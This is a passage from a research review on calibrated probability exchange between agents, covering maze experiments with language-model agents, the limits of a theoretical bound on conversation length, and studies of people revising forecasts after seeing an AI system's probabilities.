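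The fall in calibration error does not settle the question either. To measure the error, the researchers divide the range of each of the four probabilities into ten intervals, group moves whose current and previous messages fall into the same intervals, and compare the average forecast with the average outcome in each group. There are hundreds of thousands of possible groups but only about 300 moves in each run through the test mazes, so a group may well contain a single move, and then even a perfect forecast looks bad. If the forecast is 50 percent each for down and right, and the correct move is down, the measured gap is 0.71. Two agents who gave that forecast for every move would put all the moves into one group and have an error close to zero. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from messages becoming more uniform.

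### Sampled probabilities and full messages

Sampling shows what a model tends to do when it repeats a task, so it might reveal uncertainty that the model's stated probabilities don't reflect. For GPT-4.1-mini, sampled probabilities did better than stated ones and about as well as recalibrated ones. For GPT-5.4-nano, they did no better than stated ones, and recalibration had a higher average success rate than both. Recalibration also takes only one response per message, while sampling takes ten.

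The difference between the two models is consistent with the difference in their calibration. In round 2, GPT-4.1-mini often chose the same move in all ten samples, and it was usually right when it did. GPT-5.4-nano was badly overconfident whenever its samples were not unanimous. Shi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have made its answers more uniform than its knowledge justifies, but they did not test this.

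They also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send full messages in ordinary language, and success fell almost to zero. GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole map, so an inability to solve mazes does not explain the failures. But the setup put ordinary language at a disadvantage. Each agent saw only the other's latest message, whereas the agents that Davidson and colleagues tested could read the whole dialogue, and four rounds gave the agents little chance to clear up a misunderstanding about coordinates. The result shows that a short, calibrated message can work better than a long one under these conditions, but it does not establish that exchanging probabilities is better than talking in general.

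### Whether the experiments test the bound on length

These experiments barely test the bound on conversation length. Every conversation lasted four rounds, whether or not the agents already agreed, and the reported results are success rates and calibration errors, not the round in which the messages first matched.

Even with that information, four rounds would be too few. For ε = δ = 0.1, the simple bound of 1/(ε²δ) allows about 1,000 rounds, so no four-round conversation could exceed it. Raising both the tolerance and the exception rate to about 0.63 would lower the bound to four rounds, but forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would then count as agreement.

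Calibration error weakens the bound further. Goel's version applies only if β, the allowance for imperfect calibration, is below ε²δ, which is 0.001 for ε = δ = 0.1. Intervals as wide as those in the maze measurements add at least 0.2 to β, even if the messages are otherwise perfect, so the theorem would give no limit.

The two difficult moves in the table at least show how quickly the agents can agree. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first conversation would have stopped in round 2 and the second in round 3. With a tolerance of 0.05, both would have stopped in round 4.

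The experiments come closer to testing the mechanism behind the bound, which is that calibrated agents become more accurate whenever their forecasts change substantially. The trained networks improve steadily, which is consistent with this mechanism. The transcripts would also allow a more exact test, because if the messages are calibrated, the fall in squared error from one round to the next should equal the average squared change in the messages.

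### Evidence about people

No published study appears to have measured conversation calibration in people, but some experiments provide indirect evidence, the best of which is about doctors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's probabilities for each condition. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI system was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

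This is hard to reconcile with conversation calibration, because a calibrated reply never has a higher average squared error than the forecast it answers. If most radiologists were less accurate on their own than the AI system, and its forecasts did not help them on average, many of them probably gave worse replies than the forecast they had just received.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two errors. Radiologists tended to give AI forecasts too little weight, as mentioned earlier, and they treated those forecasts as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, radiologists who made only the first error would still do better with AI assistance than without it. The second error can make them do worse, because they count the same evidence twice. In principle, recalibration on pairs of forecasts could correct both errors.

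Exchanges between people can also go wrong, especially when people care about the answer. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, asked people how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others, then showed them how the beliefs of someone with a similar score changed. People responded to each other's beliefs so unevenly that their initial bias grew much stronger, but they did not respond this way to objective public information. A doctor discussing sepsis with a model has less reason for self-flattery, but may still be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis.

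Noisy calculations are another danger. Linardi (2017), in *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*, studied two people with private signals who report their revised probabilities back and forth, as in the dialogue of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. With such noise, the result is not always closer to the pooled answer than the prior they started from.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, came closest to testing the condition itself, and they measured the AI system's side. They ran a card game with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and stated how confident they were that a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw an AI system's confidence and could revise their own. The AI system's forecasts were calibrated overall, but in one group the researchers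 chose the visible cards so that participants tended to err in the same direction as the AI system.

For another group in the same situation, the researchers used data from 302 other people to recalibrate the AI system's forecasts given the participants' initial confidence. This is roughly what conversation calibration requires of a model that replies to a person. Participants' final guesses then matched the best possible guess about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was very strong among participants whose first guess had been right, but weak among the others.

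Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not check whether the participants' revised confidence was calibrated given the forecast they had just seen. Anyone could run that check for a single round using their published data, because the game recorded the forecast, the revised confidence and the colour of the card.
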